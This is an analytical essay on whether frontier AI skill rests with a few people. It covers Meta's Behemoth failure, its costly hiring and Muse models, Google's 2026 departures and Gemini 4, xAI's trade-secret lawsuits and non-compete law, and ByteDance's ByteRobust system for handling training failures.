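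In *Meta Superintelligence*, an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Zhou (2025) tried to explain why Behemoth failed. Much of their account is inference from outside the company. To save memory, Meta had split the text into fixed blocks for attention. A token at the start of a block could see earlier text only through a few special layers, a serious handicap for a model that has to reason at length. Meta apparently had no proper tests on long texts that would have exposed the problem.

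Behemoth was a mixture of experts, and Meta let each expert choose its tokens instead of using the usual method of sending each token to its best experts. This gives the experts the same amount of work during training, when they might have 128,000 tokens to choose from at once, but it works badly when the finished model is writing one token at a time. Meta switched to the usual method partway through the run, and the model came out worse than if Meta had used that method from the start. Also mid-run, Meta switched to web text from its own crawler before it had tested its cleaning process at that scale.

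Patel and colleagues also report that there were competing research directions, that nobody had the authority to choose between them, and that design changes went in without proper ablations. The rules Meta broke are easy to write down. Hugging Face stated the main one, that no change should go in untested, in a single sentence later that year, and Meta's engineers surely knew it already. Behemoth's problems therefore look more like a failure to combine what different people knew than a shortage of rare judgment.

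Leading labs make mistakes of this sort too. Patel and colleagues report that OpenAI discovered during its GPT-4.5 work that parts of the internal code it used as a test had been copied from public sources. Part of the model's apparent improvement in generalization was therefore due to memorization.

### The hires

In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, according to Entrepreneur's *Mark Zuckerberg Reveals Meta Superintelligence Labs*. Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, joined Meta as part of the deal. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had reportedly tried to buy two AI startups, Thinking Machines and Safe Superintelligence, but both refused.

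Zuckerberg announced the new group, Meta Superintelligence Labs, in a memo around the end of the month. Fortune (2025) reported that Wang would lead it with Nat Friedman, the former head of the software company GitHub. The memo named 11 new researchers and engineers. *Meta's New Superintelligence Division* (Jackson, 2025) reports that seven came from OpenAI, two from Google DeepMind, one from Anthropic and one from Sesame, an AI hardware startup. Four of the OpenAI researchers (Shengjia Zhao, Jiahui Yu, Shuchao Bi and Hongyu Ren) signed on the same Friday, according to Gurman and Wagner (2025). By mid-August, Meta had hired more than 50 researchers from rivals, according to The Blaze.

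Jason Wei, who had suggested that people do yolo runs better in a codebase they wrote themselves, also moved from OpenAI to Meta. If Wei was right, some of that skill depended on knowing OpenAI's code and did not transfer to Meta.

The campaign didn't stop people from leaving Meta. Axios' *Big-name AI founders could hit a wall* (2025) reported that Yann LeCun, Meta's long-serving chief AI scientist, was on his way out by November 2025 after clashing with the leadership over research direction. In April 2026 Meta hired three people from the team that secured OpenAI's computing power. By July one of them had quit over problems with the culture of Meta's infrastructure organization, according to *The Future of Meta Superintelligence* (Kan, Martin-Prin and colleagues, 2026).

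### What Meta offered

The price of the Scale stake is public, but the individual pay packages are mostly rumour. The $100 million figure comes from Sam Altman, who said Meta was offering OpenAI staff signing bonuses of that size and more in yearly pay. Altman was a rival losing employees, and he told those who remained that "Missionaries will beat mercenaries", according to Semafor.

Other reports differ widely. Patel and colleagues put the typical offer at $200 million over four years, about 100 times what the recruits' peers earned, and wrote that people had refused offers of a billion dollars. The Blaze reported that the co-founder of an AI lab had declined $1.5 billion. Someone who had turned Zuckerberg down told Woo, a reporter at The Information, about offers of $25 million, half of which would go in tax. Zuckerberg has said that many of the reported details were wrong but did not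 correct them.

These figures might all be true of different people, and they measure different things. A signing bonus comes early, while a four-year package may consist largely of shares that an employee loses by leaving. The refused offers don't show what Meta paid anyone. It seems safe to believe that some researchers got tens of millions of dollars, and quite likely that a few got hundreds of millions, but there is no good way to calculate an average.

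### What good judgment is worth

Such pay could still make sense for a company that spends enough on compute. Suppose a training run costs C dollars and one person's judgment raises its compute efficiency by a fraction g. The run then needs only 1/(1 + g) as much compute for the same result, so the saving is

$$\text{saving} = C\left(1 - \frac{1}{1+g}\right)$$

A 10% gain in efficiency on a $1 billion training run is worth about $91 million. An offer of $200 million over four years is $50 million a year. If the company does one $1 billion run a year, the person hired would have to raise its efficiency by about 5.3% to cover that. If the run cost $100 million, they would have to double its efficiency.

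So pay can rise tenfold without the skill becoming rarer, because companies are using the same skill on runs that cost ten times as much. Zuckerberg made a similar argument to The Information, saying that high pay for the best researchers was "actually still quite small compared to the overall investment" in data centres.

But the example assumes that Meta needs the compute it saves, that the gain holds at full size, and that someone can recognise in advance who can deliver it. The most doubtful assumption is that nobody else would have supplied the same improvement, because DeepSeek and Moonshot were publishing their own improvements.

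The pay also becomes harder to justify as the number of hires grows. If 50 people each raised efficiency by 10% and none of the gains overlapped, efficiency would rise about 117-fold (1.1^50). Meta has claimed a little over tenfold for its whole rebuilt pretraining system, which would take only about 24 such gains. Most of the hires must therefore have contributed less than a separate 10% each, at least to pretraining. Fifty people at $50 million each would cost $2.5 billion a year, which is more than any saving on a $1 billion run could cover. On $50 billion of compute, a combined efficiency gain of only about 5.3% would cover the same payroll.

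There are less flattering explanations for the prices. David Cahn, an investor at Sequoia, argued that once one company sets a price floor, the others have to respond, whether or not its judgment was accurate (summarized in TBPN Digest, 2025). Zuckerberg may also have wanted to hurt competitors. Patel and colleagues thought the offers were drastically raising rivals' cost per employee, and Altman hinted to staff that OpenAI was reconsidering its pay. Meta's hiring also deprived OpenAI of researchers, but seven people were a small part of a research staff that Mark Chen put at about 500 that December.

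Secrets probably made some recruits more valuable to Meta, but the size of the group fits better with a plan to build a working team than with a plan to buy secrets. One informed person is enough to pass on a secret, and Meta would have little reason to keep paying that person for four years. Hiring more than 50 people for their secrets would also have been wasteful, even allowing for the legal limits on what they could bring. Meta could have had several of these motives at once, so what it paid is weak evidence about how many people have the skill.

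### How many people can do it

Naveen Rao, a co-founder of MosaicML, has estimated that fewer than 1,000 people can build a frontier model. The Blaze's *Just hundreds of people control Earth's future. What do they want?* attributes a lower figure to him, "only a couple hundred people in the world", but doesn't say when or where he gave it. MosaicML sold help with training, so Rao knew the field well but also had a business interest in people believing that few could do it alone.

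The two figures need not conflict, because they may rest on different definitions of who has the skill. As an invented example, suppose a dozen companies train models near the frontier. If each has 20 people who have made the main decisions in a large run, the total is 240. If each has 80 people who have done some substantial part of the work, such as the data or the networking, the total is 960.

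Altman's "medium-sized handful" refers to people who might make future discoveries, not to everyone who can run a large training job. Ma (2025), in *Sam Altman says the AI talent war is a bet*, reports that a CNBC interviewer asked how small the group of sought-after people was and what they knew. Altman answered that companies were betting on a few people to find the remaining ideas needed for superintelligence. Someone might be excellent at running a large training job without ever finding one of those ideas.

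Altman also thought the real pool was much larger than the "few shiny names" companies were pursuing. He said OpenAI could probably find "many thousands" of suitable people, and that tens or hundreds of thousands might be capable of this kind of work. The larger figures include people who have never had the chance to do it. Altman had an obvious reason to play down the importance of the few people Meta was trying to hire, but the distinction between proven and potential ability is a good one.

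The Executive Brief's *Zuckerberg says breakthroughs need a dozen elite AI researchers, not hundreds* reports Zuckerberg's lowest number, a dozen, and he has elsewhere talked of needing 50 or 70 top researchers. These are the numbers one lab wants for a single team, and the world could contain many times more such people.

Author lists give firmer counts, but of contributors rather than people with a particular skill. The original LLaMA paper had 14 authors, GPT-4's credits list 284 names, and OPT-175B had a core team of five engineers. By 2025, 11 of the 14 LLaMA authors had left Meta. Several had joined Mistral, a Paris startup founded in 2023, so some of them had left before Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B. Even being one of only 14 authors on a successful model evidently doesn't make someone irreplaceable.

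Nobody has counted the people who have this skill. The low estimates probably include only people whom Silicon Valley recruiters already know, which in 2024 would have left out most of the engineers at DeepSeek and Moonshot. The number also depends on the year, because frontier models keep getting harder to build while the previous year's models get easier. Rao's range seems reasonable for people who have already held an important role in a frontier training run, but it is much too low for people who could learn to fill one with a year or two of access to a large cluster.

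### Muse Spark and Muse Wonder

The new group's first model, Muse Spark, came out on 8 April 2026, about nine months after Zuckerberg's memo. Muse Wonder and a stronger version, Muse Wonder Full, followed on 12 October. The testing firm Artificial Analysis compiles the Intelligence Index, which can be used to compare Meta's models with the leading ones at each stage.

| Scores from 2026 | Meta's model | Meta's score | Best rival score |
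|---|---|---|---|
| April | Muse Spark | 52 | 57 (Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4) |
| July | Muse Spark 1.1 | 51 | 60 (Claude Fable 5) |
| October, at launch | Muse Wonder Full | 56 | 58 (Claude Opus 5.5) |
| Late October and November, new tests | Muse Wonder | 44 | 58 (Claude Opus 5.5) |

Scores in different rows aren't comparable, because the tests change. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark* (2026) gave the original model 52, but by July Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.1* (2026) gave it 43. The new version's 51 was therefore an eight-point improvement, although it looks like a small decline. By September Meta had climbed to third place with Muse Spark 1.3, behind two Claude models, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 62 on Intelligence Index, Sits Third Overall* (2026). That version was available only to Meta's partners.

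At its launch, Muse Wonder Full seemed very close to the lead. *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI* (Chen, 2026) put it two points behind Claude Opus 5.5 and three ahead of GPT-6 Astra on the Artificial Analysis index. Two weeks later Artificial Analysis (2026) changed the index so that 60% of its weight came from tests with private questions or answers. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now took the top six places, with the sixth at 50, so Muse Wonder Full was apparently at least eight points behind the leader. It led just one of the nine tests, and GPT-6 Astra was now well ahead of it. The tests also covered different subjects, which could explain some of the drop. But open models tend to look weaker on private tests too, and Meta's earlier results may have been similarly flattering.

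*Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026), by Artificial Analysis, reports a score of 44 for the ordinary Muse Wonder. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro had scored 46 on the new index. So Meta had returned to the group just behind the leaders, which also included Moonshot, a Chinese startup with far less money.

Kan and colleagues were harsher about the first model, Muse Spark. They noted that it trailed DeepSeek V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6 on most benchmarks, whereas Llama 3 had once led the open models. They still expected Meta to improve quickly and thought it might well overtake Google within six months.

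### People, compute and reorganization

The best evidence that the hires were valuable is a gain in efficiency. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) says that the company rebuilt its pretraining system over nine months, and that the new recipe could reach Llama 4 Maverick's capabilities with less than a tenth of the compute. Meta estimated this by fitting a scaling law to a series of small models. More chips alone can't produce such a gain, although they let researchers run more trials.

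But Maverick was a weak model to compare against. By 2026 Meta could also read about what DeepSeek, Moonshot and Ai2 had tried since Llama 4. A competent team that copied the best published recipe would have achieved part of the tenfold gain, so the part that needed expensive recruits must be smaller, though nobody outside Meta can say by how much.

Compute had a larger role in Muse Wonder. Meta trained the model at Prometheus, its gigawatt-scale data centre in Ohio. *Muse Wonder* (2026) says that larger base models helped it do better on unfamiliar tasks than expected from the Muse Spark 1.3 trend. SemiAnalysis reported that most of Meta's additional compute was going to the new lab. In July Kan and colleagues projected that Meta would have more AI compute than either OpenAI or Anthropic by the end of the year, including what it uses for recommendations and advertising.

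Even after hiring its stars, Meta evidently thought it needed thousands of ordinary engineers to work on data. In late May 2026 it assigned about 3,000 of them to make reinforcement learning tasks full-time. It had also begun recording employees' screens to show how real office work is done. This work came too late to help the first Muse Spark but may have helped Muse Wonder.

Lambert (2026), in *RSI's human factors*, argues that Meta was right to scrap the old Llama organization, which was known for political infighting, and that the organization can matter more than the best individuals. Lambert also warns, citing xAI, that repeatedly replacing people without a plan can hold a company back. The argument for reorganizing fits what Patel and colleagues wrote about Behemoth, where skilled people were working in different directions and nobody could settle the disagreement. Giving one person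 the authority to settle it costs very little. But Meta may have needed respected newcomers to make such a change last, and it replaced the people and the organization together, so their effects are hard to separate.

The hires very likely helped Meta recover faster, but they don't seem to have brought it level with their former employers. More than a year after Meta recruited heavily from OpenAI, OpenAI's models were still ahead of Meta's, and Moonshot had reached roughly Meta's level without a comparable hiring campaign. If a few dozen people held most of the skill needed to build a leading model, Meta should have gained more from hiring so many of them.

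## Google's departures in 2026 and xAI's lawsuits: what leaves with the people

Google is the best case for studying what a company loses when well-known researchers leave. It lost most of Gemini's technical leaders in the summer of 2026 and still had the top-ranked model at the end of October.

### The departures and the forecasts

In November 2025 Google's Gemini 3 was arguably the best model in the world. In May 2026 the company promised its next flagship, Gemini 3.5 Pro, for June. It missed that date and another in mid-July (Nolan, *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, 2026) and never released the model.

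Noam Shazeer, one of Gemini's technical leads, left for OpenAI in June, and two days later John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, announced he was moving to Anthropic. Shazeer had co-written the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and Google had paid more than $2 billion to hire him and part of the team at the startup Character.AI. According to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026), such people know which ideas are worth trying and have run experiments on a huge scale, and their presence helps a lab attract other researchers.

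On 5 August four more people left together to found a startup, Discovery Loop. They were Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist; Oriol Vinyals, another Gemini lead; and two other senior figures, Quoc Le and Sanjay Ghemawat. Vinyals had joined Google 13 years earlier after a short email exchange with Dean (Constantin, 2026, *Google named the new boss of Gemini 4*). The same day, Koray Kavukcuoglu took over the daily running of Google DeepMind from Demis Hassabis. Kavukcuoglu was the only one left of the four Gemini leads who had spoken together in The Transcript Desk's *Gemini co-leads on project origins and what's next*.

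Two days later, Kan, Brookhart and colleagues wrote in SemiAnalysis's *Gemini is Cooked but GCP is Cooking* (2026) that Google's odds of having the best model again had "dropped to zero". They thought Meta and Elon Musk's xAI would probably both overtake Google by the end of the year.

### Gemini 4's results

Google unveiled Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, eight weeks after Dean left. At first it gave the model only to a small group of cybersecurity partners, according to *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4* (Mills, 2026). The article also mentions a Bloomberg report that some Google employees had found the model lacking in internal tests. Google called the report inaccurate.

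Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that Google's model scored 53 on the Intelligence Index, the same as GPT-6 Astra and 23 points above Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google's previous model of that class. Argon generated about 62,000 tokens per task, more than twice Astra's 27,000.

Two stronger versions followed quickly. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) put Carbon first on 28 October, with a score of 59 on the index, whose recent revision had pushed Meta's models down. By 18 November OpenAI and Anthropic had released better models, and Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) ranked Neon, Google's fourth model in seven weeks, third with 61.

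Google had the top-ranked model within 12 weeks of the SemiAnalysis forecast. For about two weeks in October, the forecast about Meta seemed right because Muse Wonder Full was ahead of Argon on the old index. On the revised index, Google was ahead of both Meta and xAI.

However, the failed forecast is weaker evidence about rare skill than it might seem. Kan and colleagues blamed Google's slow, timid and bureaucratic culture, not Dean or Shazeer, and criticized the company for selling more than 20% of its planned output of AI chips to Anthropic, a direct rival. They did count the loss of many reinforcement learning researchers against Google, but their forecast would have been mostly the same if the famous people had stayed.

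### Did the organization hold the knowledge?

Lambert thinks the organization can matter more than its stars, but admits to having half-believed that Google was doomed. Lambert writes that everyone knew in August that Google still had enough talent and resources to build a competitive model, but that forecasters didn't take this seriously enough.

Events before the departures offer some support for this. One DeepMind engineer told Nolan that many of the mistakes behind the delays dated from the summer of 2025, when Google failed to make coding a priority. All four leads were there at the time, which evidently wasn't enough to prevent those mistakes. Cai (2026), in *Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle*, reports that disagreements among Gemini's many project leaders, along with a shortage of chips, had left areas such as coding with too few resources.

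Cai's sources also said that Kavukcuoglu had been overseeing model development for more than a year before the reshuffle. The person in charge of the work stayed, as did most of the people doing it, so "the organization" may simply mean these people.

The other reading is that Gemini 4 was largely the work of the people who left. On 22 July, two weeks before Dean left, Google's chief executive told investors that the company had begun pretraining Gemini 4 (Pichai, 2026, *Q2 2026 earnings call*). By then the team must have settled on an architecture, an optimizer and at least the first part of the training data. Shazeer had been gone for about a month, but OpenAI began its de-risking runs for GPT-4.5 about a year before the real run. If Google worked in a similar way, Shazeer, Dean and Vinyals had plenty of time to shape the recipe. In that case, Gemini 4's pretraining is evidence that Google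 could finish a run without them, but not that it could have designed one.

Post-training is more informative, because Google very probably did most of it after 5 August. Kavukcuoglu confirmed in late September that the model had reached post-training (Golberg, 2026, *Gemini 4 arrive bien plus tôt que prévu*). Some of Argon's biggest gains were in work with software tools, which depends heavily on reinforcement learning. On Terminal Bench 4, a test of such work, it scored 57%, up from about 4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Google made these gains after losing, in Kan and colleagues' account, most of its best reinforcement learning researchers. Carbon and Neon came only weeks later, too soon for a complete new pretraining run unless Google had several going at once. The remaining staff therefore probably made those two models' gains in post-training too.

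That somewhat favours Lambert's reading. The researchers who left couldn't take their code, training tasks or experimental records, which their former colleagues could keep using.

Two other factors could be hiding a real loss of skill. A lab that has become worse at designing training recipes can make up for it by using more compute, and Pichai told investors that catching up would take "much larger base models", according to The Decoder's *Google CEO Pichai says Gemini's next leap depends on building much larger*. Kavukcuoglu credited AI systems that help design, train and debug their successors, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). That statement is weak evidence of how much the systems contributed, because Kavukcuoglu was describing a strategy that Google's leaders had been pushing.

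### What would settle it

The next generation of Gemini would be a much better test, because Google will have to choose its architecture and data without the people who left. That model may not appear until late 2027, given that Gemini 4 came nearly a year after Gemini 3. Benchmark scores alone won't be enough, so Google would also need to compare the new recipe's compute efficiency with Gemini 4's, as Meta did when it compared Muse Spark with Llama 4. If efficiency keeps improving at the old rate, the people who left were replaceable. If Google stays level with its rivals only by using far more compute, it probably lost something important.

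Google's internal records could give an earlier answer. They would show who proposed each important choice in Gemini 4 and when, and how long the remaining engineers took to diagnose faults before and after 5 August. It would also help to know how often those engineers asked their former colleagues for advice, since some of the laboratories that Collins studied got their lasers working after a few telephone calls. Google invested in Discovery Loop, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google reveals big shakeup in its AI teams as Jeff Dean leaves* (2026), so the two sides are on good terms.

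The careers of the people who left will be less useful as evidence. If OpenAI makes rapid progress in pretraining over the next year, Shazeer will be only one of many possible reasons. Discovery Loop had no staff or office when it started, and it may never try to train a leading language model.

### xAI's turnover

Lambert's counterexample is xAI, where repeated turnover held the company back. By February 2026, half of xAI's 12 founders had left, less than three years after founding it.

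A simple model shows why a company might survive one wave of departures and not several. Suppose training a model requires k separate specialties, and m people know each one. If a fraction f of the staff leaves at random, the expected number of specialties that nobody knows any more is

$$\text{specialties lost} = k\,f^{m}$$

If a lab has 100 specialties and three people who know each one, losing a tenth of its staff would lose it 100 × 0.1³, or 0.1, specialties on average, so it would probably lose none. Losing half its staff would lose it 100 × 0.5³, or 12.5, on average, which is 125 times as many specialties for five times as many departures.

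Real departures are not random. When a whole reinforcement learning team leaves together, all three people with a specialty may go at once, and the loss is much larger than the formula gives. If departures are spread out, the people who remain have time to teach the replacements. Repeated turnover is damaging partly because the next group leaves before it has finished teaching.

xAI's results fit this only loosely. Micah Hill-Smith of Artificial Analysis told Nolan in August that xAI's best model was ahead of Google's. Even in late October, xAI's Grok 4.7 beat Gemini 4 Carbon on AA-Briefcase, a test of office work, by 1638 points to 1609. The company has failed to take the lead, but it hasn't collapsed, and a rival with stable staff and the same chips might have done no better. xAI is therefore a weaker counterexample than Lambert suggests.

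### Files, secrets and skill in trade-secret law

Researchers who change employers can legally take some kinds of knowledge with them but not others. In the United States, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects information that is valuable because competitors don't know it, if the owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. It is illegal to take such information by improper means, or to use it when one knows, or should know, that someone obtained it that way, but it is legal to work out the same thing independently.

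A copied file of source code makes for the easiest trade secret case. A specific piece of information that someone remembers can also be a trade secret, and courts generally don't excuse a person for memorizing it instead of copying it. But the skill and experience a person gains on the job belong to that person.

If Moonshot had never published QK-clip, an engineer who left with the code would clearly have taken a trade secret. An engineer who took no files but told a new employer to scale the queries by the full γ and leave the shared part of the keys alone would probably have disclosed one. Anyone could have used the fact that large attention scores can destabilize a run, because it was already widely known. An engineer who had become good at spotting an unhealthy run from its curves could also have used that ability anywhere.

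Knowledge of failed experiments is harder to classify. Knowing that a method doesn't work can in principle be a trade secret, because a competitor could save money by not trying it. But an engineer who has watched a method fail can hardly propose it to a new employer. Much of a good researcher's sense of what to try consists of memories of such failures, and a court would struggle to tell a remembered result from a general instinct.

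A company that sues over a trade secret also has to describe it precisely enough for a court to distinguish it from common knowledge. It can do this for a file or a formula, but not for a skill that people can't put into words, and describing habits that nobody has noticed is nearly as hard. Trade-secret law therefore covers secrets, the part of tacit knowledge that is easiest to write down, and employees can take most of the rest to a new employer.

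### xAI's suits against Xuechen Li and OpenAI

xAI sued Xuechen Li, a former senior engineer, in August 2025. It alleged that Li had copied confidential files about its chatbot, Grok, before leaving for a job at OpenAI. In early September Judge Rita Lin, of the federal court in San Francisco, temporarily barred Li from working on generative AI at OpenAI. A company that can point to particular files may therefore get quick and severe protection against an individual.

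xAI had much less success against the company that hired its staff. Later that September it sued OpenAI, alleging a broader campaign to obtain its source code and other secrets through former employees. Lin dismissed the case in February 2026. As Mealey's' *Judge Dismisses xAI’s Employee Poaching, Trade Secrets Claims Against OpenAI* (2026) reports, Lin found that xAI had described the conduct of eight former employees but not "any misconduct by OpenAI".

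Lin gave xAI three weeks to improve its complaint. xAI asked for a six-month pause to investigate further, and OpenAI replied that xAI was trying to "bully" former employees. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026) reports that Lin refused the pause because xAI should have looked into the facts before suing.

The amended complaint focused on Li, and Lin dismissed it on 15 June. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk’s xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026), xAI had not shown that OpenAI persuaded Li to reveal anything confidential, or that OpenAI's engineers knew Li might have done so. This time the dismissal was with prejudice, so xAI can't amend the complaint again. The ruling didn't settle whether Li had copied the files, which is the subject of xAI's separate suit against Li.

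In the June ruling, Lin held that asking a new employee to talk about past work isn't the same as encouraging them to steal secrets, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) explains. This is the most important part of the ruling for the movement of tacit knowledge. A lab can hardly interview an engineer or work beside one without such conversations, and they are the usual way for people to pass on what they have never written down.

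If xAI's case had gone further, the company would still have had to prove that OpenAI used its secrets. The law firm Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* examines how a plaintiff could show that a particular stolen file or method had shaped a frontier model. Copied source code may be recognizable in the new employer's code, but a better learning rate leaves only a slightly better model. The defendant's engineers can say, often truthfully, that they found the rate through their own trials. The best evidence would be the defendant's experiment logs, which a plaintiff normally can't see until its case has survived a motion to dismiss.

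### Non-compete clauses in California and Britain

An employer who can't prove theft may prefer a contract that stops employees from joining a rival. California has refused to enforce most such contracts since 1872, and since 2024 state law has also declared them void when the employee signed them elsewhere. California's courts have also rejected the argument that an employee who takes a similar job would inevitably use the old employer's secrets. That argument would help AI labs, because employees who leave still remember which experiments failed.

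The legal scholar Ronald Gilson argued in 1999 that this rule helped Silicon Valley's technology industry outgrow the one around Boston, because employees took know-how with them when they changed firms, and each company gained some secrets as it lost others. His explanation is hard to test because the two regions differ in so many ways, but the AI labs in San Francisco do exchange staff very quickly.

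Business Insider reported in April 2025 that some of Google DeepMind's London staff had clauses barring them from working for competitors for up to a year after leaving, on full pay. For some who worked on Gemini, the period was six months. Google said it used such clauses selectively. English courts will enforce such a restriction only if it is no wider than the employer reasonably needs to protect a legitimate interest, such as its confidential information.

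The clauses delay moves to rivals but don't prevent them. Nolan names Jumper and two other AlphaFold veterans, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, among the prominent London staff who had recently left for Anthropic. But a delay can be enough to protect a secret. A year is longer than the average lag of Chinese models behind American ones, so rivals may well have already found a researcher's secrets by then. Judgment about training should stay useful for longer, though a year without a large run will weaken it.

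### Compartmentalization inside labs

A lab can also limit what its employees know. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI restricted access to its most sensitive projects, and that while it was developing o1, staff could discuss the model in shared offices only with colleagues who had clearance. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Dwarkesh Patel in 2023 that Anthropic limited how many people knew about its "compute multipliers", methods that get more out of the same compute.

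Compartmentalization has an advantage over a lawsuit because the lab doesn't have to prove anything. After the xAI ruling, a rival is free to ask a new hire about past work, but the new hire can't reveal a recipe they never saw. Compartmentalization is also one of the few measures that work equally well in California and London.

Restricting what teams can share makes learning harder, however. In a more secretive lab, the engineer who found OpenAI's torch.sum bug might not have had access to the code. Such restrictions would also have hindered the joint design of GPT-4.5 and made it even harder for Meta to combine what its groups knew while training Behemoth. Junior staff lose the most, since they learn judgment by watching more experienced people deal with problems outside their own area.

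Secrecy also makes departures more damaging. In the earlier example, three people knew each of the 100 specialties, and the lab lost almost none of them when a tenth of the staff left. If the lab lets only one person know each specialty, it would lose 100 × 0.1, or ten specialties, from the same departures. Careful records would reduce the loss, but the lab would have to guard them too.

Labs can reduce the trade-off by hiding only what is easy to steal and use, such as a list of final settings, while letting staff freely discuss failures and how to diagnose them. Even then, someone has to see the whole recipe to decide what goes into it. In a heavily compartmentalized lab, only people in the position of Gemini's co-leads would see all of it, which would make them worth more to a rival and much harder to replace.

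## ByteDance's ByteRobust: failure handling turned into software

Losing experienced people does less harm when a lab has already built what they know into software. Labs have gone furthest in doing this for the work of keeping a large run going when machines fail. Meta's engineers did much of this work by hand for OPT-175B. By 2025 ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, was training on almost ten times as many GPUs with a system called ByteRobust, which handled most failures automatically. ByteRobust used monitoring, tests and rules that engineers had written, rather than AI agents.

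### Llama 3's interruptions

Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives a good baseline. Over 54 days, the largest Llama 3 model's training job on 16,384 GPUs stopped 466 times. Meta had planned 47 of these stops. The other 419 were unexpected, and about 78% of them came from confirmed or suspected hardware trouble. That is one unexpected interruption every 3.1 hours. (Later papers often quote 2.78 hours, which matches the total including planned stops.) If each GPU fails at the same rate in a bigger cluster, the gap between failures on 100,000 GPUs would be

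$$3.1 \times \frac{16{,}384}{100{,}000} \approx 0.51 \text{ hours}$$

or about 30 minutes.

Even so, Meta kept Llama 3's effective training time, the share of clock time in which the model is making progress, above 90%. For OPT-175B, the share was between a half and two thirds, and the run needed at least 35 manual restarts. Llama 3 used more than 16 times as many GPUs and needed significant manual intervention only three times, so Meta had automated the handling of most routine failures within about two years.

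### Faults without an error message

A crash is the easiest fault to handle, because the program stops and often leaves a message that points to the broken machine. In a hang, the job stops making progress but prints nothing, and the standard software may wait 30 minutes or more before giving up. A slow machine keeps working but holds up all the others. In silent data corruption, a chip returns a wrong number without reporting an error. Slow machines and silent data corruption used to need an experienced operator, because the symptoms don't show where the fault is.

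*MegaScale* (2024), a paper on ByteDance's earlier system, describes identical jobs that ran at different speeds even though tests of single GPUs showed no faults. The engineers built a tool that timed each machine's work during real training and found that about 0.5% of the machines were substantially slower than the rest.

In another case, a job slowed gradually over the whole run, and engineers had to work out the cause from the timer's measurements. Computation time was steady, so they suspected communication. But the network's bandwidth was steady too, so they concluded that some GPUs must be starting the final exchange of gradients late. They eventually traced this to code that ran irregularly, such as the routine that clears unused memory.

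Silent corruption is worse because it looks like a software bug. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covers 23 defective GPUs from ByteDance's clusters. In one case, engineers started ten runs from the same checkpoint. The loss spiked in the first two, was normal in the next two, then spiked again in later runs at different steps. A software bug would usually cause a spike at the same step each time, so the engineers suspected the hardware. In other cases, engineers spent days or weeks looking for bugs that didn't exist. A defective GPU may get only certain operations wrong, on certain values, while its temperature and memory-error counts look normal. Testing machines when they're installed doesn't solve the problem, because about 40% of the defects appeared around a year later.

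Silent corruption is also too rare for most engineers to learn from. Lei, Zheng and colleagues, in *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, found 18 incidents in 35 million GPU-hours, or one per 1.9 million. At that rate, a company with 10,000 GPUs would see one about every eight days, which fits the estimate in Google's *Gemini* paper (2023) of one every week or two. A company with 500 GPUs would see one about every five months. Until recently, then, only people at a few large companies could have become good at recognising these faults.

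### How ByteRobust responds

*Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes how ByteRobust detects and responds to failures. The system checks the network every 30 seconds, the GPUs every 10 and the operating system every 2, whereas the default timeout is about ten minutes. It also watches for signs such as a fivefold jump in the loss or ten minutes without network traffic. If a check clearly points to one machine, ByteRobust removes it immediately. For network faults it waits for a second alert, because a failing connection often recovers by itself.

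If a job crashes and no machine is clearly at fault, ByteRobust follows a fixed series of steps. It first tests the GPUs and the connections between them. If they pass, it restarts the job in case the fault was temporary. If the job fails again, it returns to an earlier version of the training code. If that fails too, it looks for a machine that is silently corrupting the results.

For this last search, it has groups of machines repeat part of the training. Suppose there are 24 machines, numbered from 0 to 23. The software first puts them into six groups of four neighbours, then regroups them by the remainder when their number is divided by six. If machine x is faulty, the groups that fail in the two rounds are

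$$a = \left\lfloor \frac{x}{4} \right\rfloor, \qquad b = x \bmod 6$$

If group 3 (machines 12 to 15) fails in the first round and group 1 (machines 1, 7, 13 and 19) fails in the second, the fault is in machine 13, the only one in both groups. Two rounds can be enough for thousands of machines, provided only one is faulty and the fault shows up both times.

ByteRobust seldom needs the group search, which resolved only 1.2% of failures across 19 jobs on at least 9,600 GPUs. Removing a machine straight after a live check resolved 32.5%, trying again resolved 22.7%, and going back to earlier code resolved 9.2%. Knowing what to suspect first is a large part of an operator's skill, and ByteDance has turned that knowledge into a list that another company can copy.

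ByteRobust uses a different method for hangs and slow machines. It collects a stack trace from every process, which lists the functions the process is in the middle of running. Most healthy processes should have the same trace. The software finds the processes whose traces differ, identifies the group of machines they have in common, and removes the whole group before anyone knows the exact cause. For a slow job, it repeats the comparison every ten seconds and removes the group that stands out most over five rounds.

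In a 9,600-GPU job, this can mean removing eight machines when only one or two are faulty. Setting aside seven healthy machines for a whole day wastes about 1,340 GPU-hours, while stopping all 9,600 GPUs for an hour and a half wastes 14,400. ByteDance once spent longer than that diagnosing a hang by hand. In one case, ByteRobust removed six machines and restarted training. Several days of testing then showed that two of the six had defective GPUs.

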